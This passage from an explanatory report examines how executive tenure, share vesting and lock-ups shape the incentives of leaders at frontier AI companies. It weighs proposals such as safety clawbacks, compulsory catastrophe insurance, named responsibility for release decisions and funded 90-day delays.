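| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, over 5 years | 3 years | 4 years | From about May 2027, if the lock-up lasts the customary 180 days | About $900 billion, over 90% of it due after September 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, about 16 years | 1 year, on the board of its parent, Alphabet | 4 years | Normally at vesting | Alphabet owns much of its computing power |
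| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 22 years | 1 year | 4 years | Normally at vesting | Some cloud contracts run to 2031 or later |

Altman's figure doesn't subtract the five days he was out of office in 2023, and Hassabis's includes the years before Google bought DeepMind. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI, has run SpaceX since 2002. All five are founders or co-founders, which probably explains most of the difference from other companies. Their figures cover only their time served so far, whereas half of all chief executives have left for good by the end of their sixth year.

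A director's term is a limited guide to how long she will serve. Alphabet's shareholders vote on every director each year, but they can keep re-electing the same people, and the founders hold a majority of the votes.

Tenures have been short among the people responsible for safety. From July 2023 to April 2025, five people publicly led OpenAI's superalignment team, the alignment work that followed it, or its preparedness team, which assesses severe risks: Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, John Schulman, Aleksander Madry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. None spent a full year in those posts. Sutskever and Leike led superalignment together for about ten months, Madry and Quiñonero Candela each led preparedness for about nine, and Schulman led alignment for about three.

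This method makes the turnover look somewhat worse than it was. Leike had worked on alignment at OpenAI since 2021, and Madry and Quiñonero Candela moved to other jobs there. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, so nobody could have led it for longer. The count also covers only one company, in an unusually turbulent period. Hubinger has led his team at Anthropic since early 2024, when it was new. Still, a safety chief who serves for nine months may never see what happens to a model she approved, and her successor may not know which of her warnings the chief executive ignored.

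Companies have committed to buying computing power for longer than most of their staff have to stay. Anthropic's October filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Paying off Anthropic's full $900 billion in commitments at next year's rate would take almost thirteen years. It should take less time than that because the payments will rise, but much of the money will fall due after today's new recruits have vested.

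Anthropic also made these commitments quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that the company signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. An executive can therefore commit the company for years before her first shares vest. If the danger grows later in the decade, the people deciding whether to slow down will inherit financial commitments that others made.

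### Is four years of vesting enough?

If the most serious danger is two to four years away, whether an executive's four-year vesting lasts until then depends on when in the four years she makes her decision. If it does last that long, a short financial horizon would be a poor explanation for haste.

Suppose Ana Ruiz, the imaginary head of research, approves a model on 2 January 2028, a year after she started. Her company has not listed yet, so she can't sell any shares until late December 2029, and some vest later than that. On average, she will have to wait about 2.2 years to sell each of her 40,000 shares. In the earlier worked example, skipping a safety test raised the share price by 5% and the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points. Under those assumptions, her wait is long enough to make her want the test if the failure would take an average of up to about three years to appear, but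 not if it would take five.

If she faces the same choice on 2 January 2030, she can sell 30,000 of her shares the same day and the rest over the following year, so her average wait is now about two months. Her shares still vest over four years under her contract, but she would gain by skipping the test even if the failure took an average of only a year to appear.

The company could lengthen her wait by giving her new shares each year, as many technology companies do. But the new shares would have to be worth a lot compared with those she can already sell. At a company whose value has multiplied, the first grant may be worth far more than all the later ones.

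If the customary lock-up applies to Anthropic's listing, many of its staff will be able to sell vested shares from about May 2027, early in the period when the AI Futures Project expects the most dangerous progress. The listing shortens their financial horizon just as their decisions become more important. Staff at Google and Meta have long been able to sell their shares as they vest.

Four-year vesting is too short to cover harm that takes decades, and so is the seven-year period in which British banks can claw back bonuses. The horizon problem is therefore more serious if AI's effects are slow, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, than if they are fast, as the AI Futures Project expects.

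Leaders may also care about much more than their shares. A chief executive who expects a catastrophe in 2028 presumably expects to suffer from it. At least one member of OpenAI's board thinks an AI takeover could be months away, according to an Ars Technica report in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Giving such leaders longer terms would not make the danger feel closer to them.

### People who expect the world to change

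Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon may not care much about money she will receive afterwards. She might think that a catastrophe will make it worthless, or that AI will make everyone so rich that it no longer matters. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of this each year. A dollar due in four years is then worth about 41 cents to her today, and a dollar due in ten years about 11 cents, even if she has no other reason to prefer money sooner. Making her wait ten years for her shares would therefore give her little reason to be careful about anything that happens after the first few years.

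This would be a serious problem for deferred pay, which would have the weakest effect on the people who take AI's power most seriously. But an upheaval could also make the shares far more valuable. If Ana thinks the first company to build a superhuman AI researcher will be worth ten times as much, she will want to keep her shares and make sure her company is first.

How leaders handle their own money is some evidence of what they expect. AI Forecast Ledger, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's seven founders sold nearly $2 billion of shares in the November listing, only about 1.4% of their combined holding. People who thought money would soon be worthless would want to sell more and spend it, so the founders seem to expect their shares to matter for a while. This evidence is weak, however, because heavy selling by founders at a listing alarms new investors, which gives them another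 reason to sell little.

Anthropic's computing contracts don't settle whether the company is planning for the 2030s, because a company that expects the world to change before most of the payments are due might also sign them.

In July 2026, Altman said he was looking past superintelligent AI to what might follow. According to Fortune (2026), he had not thought about "the next thing" for more than ten years. Taken literally, this means OpenAI's head spent a decade giving little thought to what would come after the company's main goal. That fits the worry that leaders who aim for a single enormous event may neglect what comes after it, though it would be unfair to build a theory on one casual remark.

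Believing in short timelines can make pay matter less to a leader without making her reckless, since she may still care about people. Kokotajlo expected advanced AI soon when he left OpenAI, and he was still ready to give up most of his family's wealth to keep his freedom to speak. The sacrifice may even have been easier if he thought the money would matter less in a few years. When pay has less influence, a leader's judgement and values matter more, and these are harder for a board to write into a contract.

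### Four leaders who said the pace was too fast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) summarises his three proposed steps: outside evaluators would get the same access as employees at the leading companies, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be a global agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

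Altman replied within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

These four men have led their companies for very different lengths of time, from under six years to twenty-four, and their financial incentives also differ widely. Musk owns a large part of SpaceX and Amodei about 1% of Anthropic, while the 2025 restructuring gave Altman no shares in OpenAI. Hassabis runs a subsidiary of a company that other founders control. If short tenure or the wish to sell shares caused the haste, we would expect the leaders with the longest tenures and the least to sell to have moved more slowly. But all four companies have kept racing, and all four leaders now say that the race is too fast or that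 slowing it is the right direction.

Competition explains this better. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. He thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

The statements don't prove sincerity, because a leader gives up very little by calling for everyone to slow down. The call makes him look responsible and shifts the blame for his own speed to his rivals. Five days after the essay, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since President Trump attacked it. The offer to give evaluators access is better evidence of sincerity, because that access could expose a company's mistakes, but the offer doesn't require anyone to slow down.

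Rosenbacke and colleagues also summarise the leaders as saying that none of them can slow down alone. This is too strong, because OpenAI had paused some of its training a month earlier without waiting for anyone. A company can slow down alone if it accepts the consequences, but it can't make its competitors slow down too. The American government could, but two days after Amodei's essay Trump called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy".

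## Proposals to lengthen horizons at AI companies

The American government is unwilling to slow every AI company at once, so most proposals for changing AI leaders' incentives rely on steps that a single company could take. Few companies have taken any of these steps. Microsoft links a small part of its chief executive's bonus to security, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. No frontier AI company appears to have adopted a safety clawback, which would let it take back executives' pay after a serious safety failure. British banks have had a similar power for more than a decade, so their rules are a natural starting point for designing one.

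### Designing a safety clawback

A safety clawback should cover the few people who decide whether to train or release a model, such as the chief executive and the heads of research and safety. Extending it to every engineer would make hiring harder and punish people who had no say in those decisions. The clawback also has to cover restricted stock units that vest with time, because these can make up most of an executive's pay and the American clawback rule for listed companies leaves them out.

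Clawbacks are harder to use against founders, because an ordinary clawback doesn't cover shares they have owned for years. A founder could agree by contract to give up some of her shares after a serious failure, but if she controls the board, she would largely be setting the terms herself.

A company could let an executive sell half of her shares after one year and the other half after seven, and keep the right to recover the money from the first half until year seven. British banks can normally claw back a bonus for seven years. The seven years should start when she approves a model, not when she receives the shares, because the danger begins with the approval.

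When a company can take back an executive's pay, the choice of trigger matters more than the number of years. The company could take the money back after an accident, but the accident may come years after the mistake, and a careful executive can be unlucky. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend judging the decision rather than its outcome, with a reviewer asking whether the executive disclosed the evidence, stated what was uncertain and answered warnings in writing. They compare punishing bad outcomes to judging surgeons by their death rates, which can lead a surgeon to refuse the sickest patients. The comparison is imperfect, since the public may want AI executives to refuse the riskiest releases. But punishing only bad outcomes would also spare an executive who skipped a test and avoided an accident by luck.

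The clawback should therefore apply if an executive approves a model without a required test, hides a result, or overrides a warning without giving written reasons, even if no harm follows. In the example of Ana Ruiz, the imaginary head of research, an investigation in 2032 found that she had approved a model whose tests were incomplete. The clawback would apply then, while the company could still finish the tests and perhaps withdraw the model. If it applied only after an accident, it might not take effect until 2036, when the model did its worst damage.

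The board is a poor judge of such cases, because the directors may have supported the release themselves. Wells Fargo's board cut its chief executive's pay only after a public scandal. An outside panel would be better if the company couldn't control it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing the independence of outside supervisors by asking who can fire them and who pays their pensions. They propose a common fund that all participating companies pay into and an independent body runs. This fund could also pay the panel. At Anthropic, the trustees, who own no shares, could choose the panel's members.

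The clawback has to continue after the executive leaves, or she could escape it by resigning. But she should not lose any vested shares for leaving or for criticising the company. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, former employees could lose theirs for criticism. The executive would also need access to the company's records to defend herself against a clawback.

### What the executive would stand to lose

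In the earlier worked example, skipping a safety test raised the value of an executive's $100 million of shares by 5%, but it also raised the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, with the ruin coming five years later on average.

Suppose she skips the test and sells half of her shares after one year and half after seven. About 18% of the extra failures happen by year one and 75% by year seven, so she can expect, in millions of dollars,

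52.5 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.18) + 52.5 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.75) ≈ 100.1

Deferring half of her shares removes most of the gain from skipping the test, but she still has no financial reason to run it. If the company can also recover the early half after a failure by year seven, all of her equity is at risk for seven years:

105 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.75) ≈ 97.1

She would now run the test. The table gives the same calculation for slower and less likely failures, in millions of dollars. She runs the test if the figure is below 100.

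| If she skips the test | 10 points of added risk, average wait 5 years | 10 points, average wait 10 years | 10 points, average wait 20 years | 1 point, average wait 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells everything after 1 year | 103.1 | 104.0 | 104.5 | 104.8 |
| Sells half after 1 year, half after 7 | 100.1 | 101.9 | 103.2 | 104.5 |
| The same, but the company can recover the early half until year 7 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 101.9 | 104.2 |

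The clawback gives her the same incentive as a seven-year ban on selling anything, but lets her use half of the money in the meantime. The figures assume that the company always gets the money back. With an average wait of five years, even a small chance of recovery would be enough to make her run the test, because she is already almost indifferent about running it. With an average wait of ten years, she would run it only if recovery were at least 87% likely.

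In the last column, she gains by skipping the test even if recovery is certain, so a trigger based on her decision helps most there. If the company can take all of her equity when it discovers that she skipped the test, a little over a 4% chance of discovery is enough to make her run it in every column. The penalty no longer depends on how likely the catastrophe is or whether it would hurt the share price.

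A safety clawback can address harm to outsiders as well as an executive's short horizon, but only if someone enforces it. Shareholders who profit from an early release have little reason to want the executive punished for it, so the enforcing panel's independence from shareholders is probably more important than whether the holding period is five years or seven.

### Hidden mistakes, rival offers and wage law

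A clawback could encourage executives to hide their mistakes. Suppose an executive finds a dangerous flaw in a model she approved, and would lose $50 million if the panel blamed her. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that someone else will find the flaw, staying silent costs her $15 million on average. Halving the penalty for people who come forward would not remove this incentive, because reporting would still cost her $25 million.

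American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. An AI company could do the same for honest mistakes. Forgiving deliberate shortcuts would remove the deterrent against them, so the company would have to rely on other staff to report those. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord on Toyota's production lines that any worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment.

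Rivals could also lure executives away with shares that carry no conditions. This is a serious obstacle in AI, where OpenAI has dropped its initial vesting period. But a clawback is less of a burden than a long ban on selling for an executive who intends to follow the rules. If she sees a 2% chance that the panel will wrongly take her $100 million, an identical offer without a clawback is worth only $2 million more to her. An executive who expects to cut corners would find the rival's offer much more attractive, but the company may be better off without such an executive.

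If all the leading companies adopted the clawback, none would lose staff over it. But competitors that agree on how to pay people risk breaking antitrust law, so a government would probably have to impose the rule. The rule would also need to include the British requirement that a new employer honour the old employer's decisions about replacement awards.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid. A company could dispute whether shares count as wages, but cancelling shares that the executive had not yet earned would be legally safer. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court let Citigroup keep the restricted shares of an employee who had resigned before they vested. An AI company could therefore put the money from the early half into an outside account and make it the executive's only in year seven. She could not spend it until then,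 though, which would make the offer less attractive. A federal law that required recovery would probably override California's rule.

The last difficulty is that a catastrophe may leave nobody to collect the money. If the company goes bankrupt, its contracts could pass the right of recovery to a fund for the victims, but no contract would matter after a disaster that ended ordinary economic life. A penalty for skipping the test could still influence an executive who expects such a disaster, because she might have to pay it beforehand, while her money was still worth something.

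### Microsoft's bonus for security

Microsoft, which also builds its own AI models, already links some pay to one kind of safety, security against hackers. After hackers got into officials' accounts in 2023 and the accounts of Microsoft's own leaders in early 2024, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus. He received $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million (Fortune, 2024). CIO Dive puts his total pay that year at more than $79 million, so he gave up about 6% of what he would otherwise have earned. The board's usual measures would have paid him the full bonus, so the cut depended on his asking for it.

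The following year, Microsoft made security a separate part of his bonus. The table shows his target pay for the year to June 2025, based on the percentages in the proxy statement Microsoft sends to shareholders before their annual vote.

| Part of Nadella's pay | Target |
|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million |
| Cash bonus for revenue and profit | $5.25 million |
| Cash bonus for security | $0.75 million |
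| Cash bonus for products, customers and culture | $1.5 million |
| Shares for growth in commercial cloud revenue | $35 million |
| Shares for growth in consumer services revenue | $7.5 million |
| Shares for growth in Xbox revenue | $7.5 million |

Growth in revenue from Xbox games and services was worth ten times as much to Nadella as security was. The board gave him 140% of the target for security, or about $1.05 million. A score of zero on security would have left him with 99% of his total target pay. His latest pay fell to $90.6 million because of weaker Xbox revenue, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*.

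The security score also partly measures effort. The board credited Nadella with committing the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, which doesn't show how much safer customers were. And the goal was to keep hackers out, not to stop Microsoft's AI models from causing harm.

This bonus does little to lengthen Nadella's horizon, because the board awards it every year. It makes him bear a very small part of the harm to customers, and it doesn't slow the race, since his share awards reward growth in cloud and AI revenue. Microsoft can claw back pay after misconduct as well as after a restatement of its accounts, so it might recover pay from an executive who hid a test result, but perhaps not from one who made a serious mistake in good faith.

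A board could give safety more weight by making it a condition of the share awards. For example, Nadella might receive none of the shares awarded for growth in a year when outside evaluators found that the company had skipped a required test. About $50 million of his pay would then depend on safety, instead of $750,000.

### Insurance premiums due this year

Suppose an insured AI company skips a test, which raises the annual chance of a $20 billion claim by 0.1 percentage points. An insurer that knows this should raise the annual premium by at least $20 million, so the cost appears in this year's accounts.

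The premium covers only a small part of the harm to outsiders. If the accident would do $10 trillion of damage, skipping the test adds an average of $10 billion a year in expected damage, 500 times the $20 million increase in the premium. That increase would matter little to a company with Anthropic's revenue, so insurers would have more influence through the conditions they set than through the price. Trout notes that they can monitor customers, require safety practices and refuse to insure. If the law made insurance compulsory, a refusal could stop a release.

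Trout recommends a law that requires developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents. The law would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer using one would in effect be insuring itself. Ideally, a few major developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer, known as a mutual. Each would help pay for the others' accidents, and so would have a reason to want its rivals to test their models properly. This could weaken the race among the members, but not their race with developers in countries without such a law.

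Insurers can be short-sighted too. Underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, may sell cheap policies now and leave the losses to their successors. Regulation partly limits this. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. But insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes, and the one that most underestimates the danger may offer the lowest price and win the business. A single mutual insurer owned by AI developers would avoid this price competition, but its owners might prefer low premiums to strict conditions.

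Trout doubts that such an insurer will emerge without a law, and no government appears to have passed one. Even with a law, the nuclear industry's experience suggests that the public might bear the largest losses. When the United States required insurance for nuclear power, insurers and operators insisted that the government back the coverage.

### A name on every decision

An executive's record of decisions stays with her even after she sells her shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to name one person who is responsible for each important decision and to write down the reasons before acting. The record would say who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. It would cover the choice of tests and decisions to classify incidents as minor, as well as the final release.

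An independent supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary. Only the supervisor would see objectors' names, so that junior staff could speak up safely. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning. If Ana did so and resigned in 2031, for example, her name would still be there in 2036.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want every AI agent to have a named owner and an expiry date, because an agent can keep following instructions long after the person who wrote them has moved on. The agent would stop unless someone renewed it. A company could adopt this part of the proposal without revealing anything useful to its rivals.

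Naming the leader responsible for a decision lengthens her horizon if she cares about her reputation, and it can make her consider harm that never affects the share price. It has less effect on a leader who sincerely believes the world needs her company to win. Companies might also name a safety chief for decisions the chief executive made, so the named person has to be senior enough to refuse.

Recording decisions carefully would do little to slow the race, because a company could do so and still release models as quickly as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that companies also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Each company would say in advance which checks it must finish before starting the next model.

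AI companies have adopted only parts of this plan. Anthropic's scaling policy specifies which two officials make the final decision, and the promised evaluators would see more than outsiders do now. But Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described how anyone outside the company could stop a release.

### Paying for a 90-day delay

An executive may have the authority to delay a model and still feel that the company can't afford it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards ask the finance chief to work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The finance chief would estimate which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe its customers, and how the delay would affect its cash, its forecasts to investors and its executives' pay. The estimate is meant to show whether using a safeguard would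 cause a financial crisis, and Sharma doesn't suggest that every model should wait 90 days.

Anthropic has enough cash for such a delay, during which it would owe about $17 billion for computing power and related equipment at next year's rate. But it could still fall behind its competitors. According to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median gap between one leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. A 90-day delay would therefore span almost two release cycles, compared with about half a cycle in 2023.

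Funding a delay mainly addresses the horizon problem, because it lets a board accept a bad quarter to protect the company's future. It doesn't make the company pay for harm to others. It might slow the race a little, as some models of the race predict, if competitors believed the company would use the money to wait.

Executives' pay could still work against the plan, because a safety delay reduces any bonus that depends on annual revenue. The board could agree in advance to postpone the revenue target by the length of any delay its safety committee orders, and ask lenders whose financing depends on revenue to do the same. Sharma also wants the board to decide beforehand who can overrule a pause, and to require that person to record the reasons before the release.

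No frontier AI company appears to have published a plan of this kind. Sharma wants boards to prepare for a delay more than six times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause in training in August 2026.
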